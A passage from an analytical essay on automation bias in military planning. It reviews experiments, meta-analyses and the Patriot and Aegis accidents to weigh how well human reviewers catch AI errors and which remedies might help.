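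A later study, *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), measured mistakes by giving the same task to 236 West Point cadets and comparing them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. The analysis covered the easier rounds, in which participants could check the picture against a guide. When the AI's advice was wrong, cadets switched to its answer 8.3% of the time and the comparison group 18.2%, after adjustment for differences such as practice scores and AI background. Cadets switched nearly twice as often when the adviser, human or AI, was described as extensively tested.

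Both rates probably understate how easily people were misled, because the study seems to include rounds in which the AI agreed with the participant's first answer. Participants who had already chosen the wrong answer could not switch to it. The study counts 1,592 easy rounds with AI advice, close to the total of about 1,560 expected from 702 people playing five easy rounds each with a four-in-nine chance of advice. The same problem affects the finding that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of rounds, because many participants may already have given the correct answer.

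Identifying an aircraft is very different from reviewing a plan. All the evidence was in one picture, and participants had committed to an answer before they saw the advice. Kahn and colleagues suggest that training explains the cadets' better results but say they cannot prove it. The cadets had also volunteered, and they took the test in 2025, three years after the public did.

Shaw and Nave of the Wharton School ran three experiments with 1,372 people for *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (2026). They used puzzles designed so that the first answer to come to mind is often wrong. In a puzzle of this type, a radio and a battery cost $110 together, and the radio costs $100 more than the battery. Many people say the battery costs $10, but it costs $5. Participants could consult an AI chatbot that had hidden instructions to answer some puzzles correctly and others incorrectly.

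Participants consulted the chatbot on more than half of the puzzles. In the first experiment, their accuracy was 25 percentage points higher when the chatbot was right, and 15 points lower when it was wrong, than when they worked without it. Using it also made people more confident, even after it had misled them. The second experiment added time pressure, and the third added payment for correct answers and feedback after each puzzle. In both, a faulty chatbot still lowered accuracy.

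Gupta (2026) reports two further figures from this research in *There is no battlefield exception to human-centered AI*, an opinion article in Stanford's student newspaper. Users followed wrong answers about three-quarters of the time, and a 30-second limit roughly tripled the odds that they would accept a wrong answer instead of overriding it. If the starting rate was three in four, tripling the odds from 3:1 to 9:1 would raise it to nine in ten. Shaw and Nave are more guarded in their abstract, where they say that time pressure changed baseline performance but did not eliminate the pattern.

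In one respect, these puzzles are more like plan review than the aircraft pictures are, because people could get a complete answer from the machine before working out their own. But each puzzle was short and had one right answer. A staff has expert knowledge and colleagues to consult, but far more to check.

Time pressure matters most in targeting. A thousand strikes in 24 hours, the pace widely cited for the recent US war with Iran, leaves about 86 seconds for each decision, according to an essay in War on the Rocks. That assumes a single team deciding one strike at a time. Twenty teams working in parallel would have nearly half an hour for each. A campaign staff has days or weeks to plan, though Scale AI proposes that commanders use AI to cut this to a single night.

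### How the value of review shrinks

The earlier calculation of accumulated errors used a reviewer who catches 80% of them. If people follow a machine's wrong answers three-quarters of the time, they catch only 25% of its errors. The table otherwise uses the same assumptions as before, including a machine that gets 1% of steps wrong.

| Share of errors caught | Errors left per 1,000 steps | Steps at 50% success | Chance that a 100-step plan succeeds |
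|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 69 | 37% |
| 25% | 7.5 | 92 | 47% |
| 50% | 5 | 138 | 61% |
| 80% | 2 | 346 | 82% |

A reviewer who catches 25% of errors makes the feasible plan only a third longer, while one who catches 80% makes it five times as long. The share of errors caught also depends on the kinds of errors in the plan. If 60% of the errors are omissions, a reviewer who catches 25% of omissions and 80% of other errors will catch 47% overall.

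The table also leaves out any errors the reviewer introduces. If she catches 25% of the errors but wrongly changes one correct step in 400, the harm cancels the benefit. If she wrongly changes one in 200, her review makes the plan worse.

*The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* (Kahn, 2025) describes a case in which human correction does harm. The US Navy tells F/A-18 pilots to keep their hands off the control stick during a catapult launch, because manual correction makes a crash more likely. The pilot still monitors the launch and remains responsible for it. The Navy can write such a rule because a catapult launch is a narrow, well-understood manoeuvre, whereas no military staff has comparable experience of an AI system planning a campaign.

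A more accurate machine may make its reviewer less careful. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, who found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate aids than with aids whose accuracy varied. In a hypothetical case, if developers cut the machine's error rate from 1% to 0.2%, but the reviewer relaxes and catches 25% of errors instead of 80%, the rate of errors left after review falls only from 0.2% to 0.15%.

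### Whether the team beats its better member

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments that measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the teams scored 0.64 standard deviations (Hedges' g) higher than people alone, but 0.23 lower than whichever of people or AI did better alone.

When people were better than the AI at a task, the team beat both, by 0.46 over the people alone. When the AI was better, the team fell 0.54 short of the AI alone. One group of researchers found both patterns using the same experimental design and an AI that was right 73% of the time in both tasks. People spotted fake hotel reviews with 55% accuracy alone and 69% with the AI, which was still worse than the AI alone. For pictures of birds, people scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues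 suggest that people who are good at a task also know better when to overrule the machine.

Premise 5 therefore depends on premise 4. If people plan campaigns better than AI systems do, a team of both may well do better than either alone, but if the AI system plans better, the person is likely to overrule it when it is right.

The 2024 analysis mostly covered older kinds of AI. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) made the same comparisons for generative AI, using 420 papers with almost no overlap with the earlier set. Teams beat people alone by 0.53 and fell short of the better partner by 0.35. Only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons included the AI working alone, so the second figure is based on far less data. AI agents also found the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only small samples by hand. Even so, the pattern matches the one they had found with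 a conventional review.

Most experiments in the 2024 analysis asked people to choose among fixed options, much as a commander chooses among courses of action. In these, the team scored 0.27 lower than the human or the machine alone, whichever did better. When the task was to create something, such as text or an image, the team scored 0.19 higher, but with only 34 results, that difference could be due to chance. If staff work follows the same pattern, people contribute more by helping to write a plan than by approving it at the end, which is the usual role of a person in the loop.

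These averages can't show whether a team prevents rare disasters. A reviewer might make 99 plans slightly worse but stop the hundredth from stranding a brigade without fuel. The force would still want her, even if her average score were lower than the machine's. The right comparison also depends on why the person is there. If the law requires a responsible human in any case, the useful comparison is between the team and a person working alone, and both analyses found that the team does better on average.

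### Patriot and Aegis

Armed forces can also influence how much their people defer to a machine. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, compare two US air-defence systems and the services that run them. They describe the Army's approach to its Patriot missiles as biased towards the system, and the Navy's approach to Aegis, its warships' combat system, as biased towards the human.

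Trusting the machine and overriding it have both led to deaths. In 2003, two accidents involving Patriot batteries and friendly aircraft killed three people. Horowitz and Kahn attribute them to a chain of human and machine failures that began with an error in an automated aid and continued because Army practice favoured the automated settings. In 1988, the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification. Teaching crews to distrust the machine might have prevented the Patriot accidents, but it would have made the Vincennes crew's mistake more likely.

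*Machine Failing* (Ding, 2024) traces both sets of accidents to flaws in how the military buys and develops software. Ding also discusses another Patriot failure, in which specialists knew that the system tracked missiles less precisely after running for a long time. They had written a patch but gave it low priority because they didn't expect crews to go so long without restarting the computer. If Ding is right, making operators more alert would help little, because they can't correct a fault that only the developers know about.

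These crews had seconds or minutes to judge a single aircraft, so their task only loosely resembles staff planning. But their accidents, unlike the experiments, involved trained people in real operations. Breaking Defense quotes an Army general who described Patriot duty as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom, followed by one minute of panic". Staff work has a parallel to those long quiet periods, since an officer who has approved a sound ammunition order every day for two months may read the next one less carefully.

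Staffs also have defaults for handling AI drafts. One headquarters might issue a draft as the order unless somebody objects. Another might require a section chief to write down why each main assumption still holds before the draft can go forward. Both have a human in the loop, but the first repeats the Patriot crews' habit of accepting the machine's output by default.

### Remedies and the evidence for them

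Wilcox and Metcalf want planners to think about a problem before they show it to an AI system. This could help with omissions as well as anchoring, because an officer who has already listed what the port depends on can compare her list with the draft. But the War College team had to wait before using Donovan and still anchored on its plan. Waiting may do little unless people write down their own analysis while they wait. The aircraft experiments don't test whether answering first helps, because every participant answered before seeing the advice.

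Another proposal is to review a plan at set points. *Human-Machine Planning* (Chapa and Cantu, 2025) recommends that planning teams be required to bring in AI output at checkpoints that include initial mission analysis, the comparison of courses of action and risk assessment. It draws on the Marine Corps's Command and Staff College, where a small number of students used a language model in four of the year's five planning exercises. The students used it mostly in mission analysis and less in later steps, and often preferred to ask one another.

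Chapa and Cantu's checkpoints are meant to keep the AI in use rather than to catch its errors, but a staff could use the same meetings to name the plan's main assumptions and ask whether each still holds. Once the operation begins, the staff could also look at some of the plan's consequences, as the resource problem was visible after thirty minutes of the War College game. Meetings at that stage come too late for decisions such as what to load on the ships.

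The Marine students were also more eager to use the tool outside their own specialty. An Army artillery officer, for example, was more eager to use it when the exercise made him a supply or information planner. That is a reasonable way to learn the basics of an unfamiliar job, but he would be less likely than a supply officer to notice what the tool had left out. A headquarters could have a specialist review whatever a non-specialist drafts with AI. The findings come from surveys and usage records. Chapa and Cantu say the college did not judge success by the quality of the plans, so we can't tell from these findings whether the tool improved the plans.

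Training people on a system's failures has the most support, though all of it is indirect. The cadets, who study both AI and military decision-making, followed wrong advice less often than the public did. Wilcox and Metcalf recommend making models fail in training so planners see their limits. CSET's 2025 report on decision support calls for exams for operators involved in lethal operations, regular certification of units, and a record of each system's flaws and its users' mistakes. But the Wharton participants who received payment and feedback still did worse when the chatbot was wrong, so knowing that a system makes mistakes does not fully protect people.

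Such training also goes out of date. An officer who learned in 2025 that GPT-4o overlooked resource limits may keep looking for that fault in a newer model that fails in other ways. *One Team, One Fight* (2025), a RAND study for the US Army on the difficulties of pairing soldiers with AI, says that the best staffs learn their commander's style and needs over time. It probably also takes time to learn where a particular model tends to go wrong, and a headquarters that replaces its model every few months would keep losing that knowledge. RAND also expects lessons from civilian work to need substantial adaptation for military use, which is a reason for caution about most of the experiments described here.

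The War on the Rocks essay suggests using a second AI system to challenge the first one's targeting recommendations. This would be fast, and a staff could check plans the same way. But Vaccaro and colleagues, who used a second model to check their own software, warn that models from different families may still make similar errors. Two models trained on much the same text might both leave the cranes out of a plan.

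Dividing the work between people and AI may help more than adding another check. In the 2026 analysis, teams did better when people and AI handled different parts of a task, although that finding is exploratory and may reflect other differences between the experiments. In a planning staff, the machine might track stocks and recalculate loads while officers decide which assumptions matter. Researchers had hardly tested such arrangements before 2024, and only three of the 106 experiments in the earlier analysis assigned separate subtasks in advance.

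Finally, Wilcox and Metcalf advise users to stop and work without AI whenever they begin to lose their understanding of a plan. Some of the evidence that people lose skills by relying on AI comes from medicine. Shaw and Nave cite research on endoscopy in which doctors who repeatedly deferred to an AI system became worse at diagnosis without it. Doctors can practise on patients every week, but few officers plan more than a handful of campaigns, so officers would have to get most of their practice in exercises. Instructors could plant errors in the AI's drafts and count how many each staff finds.
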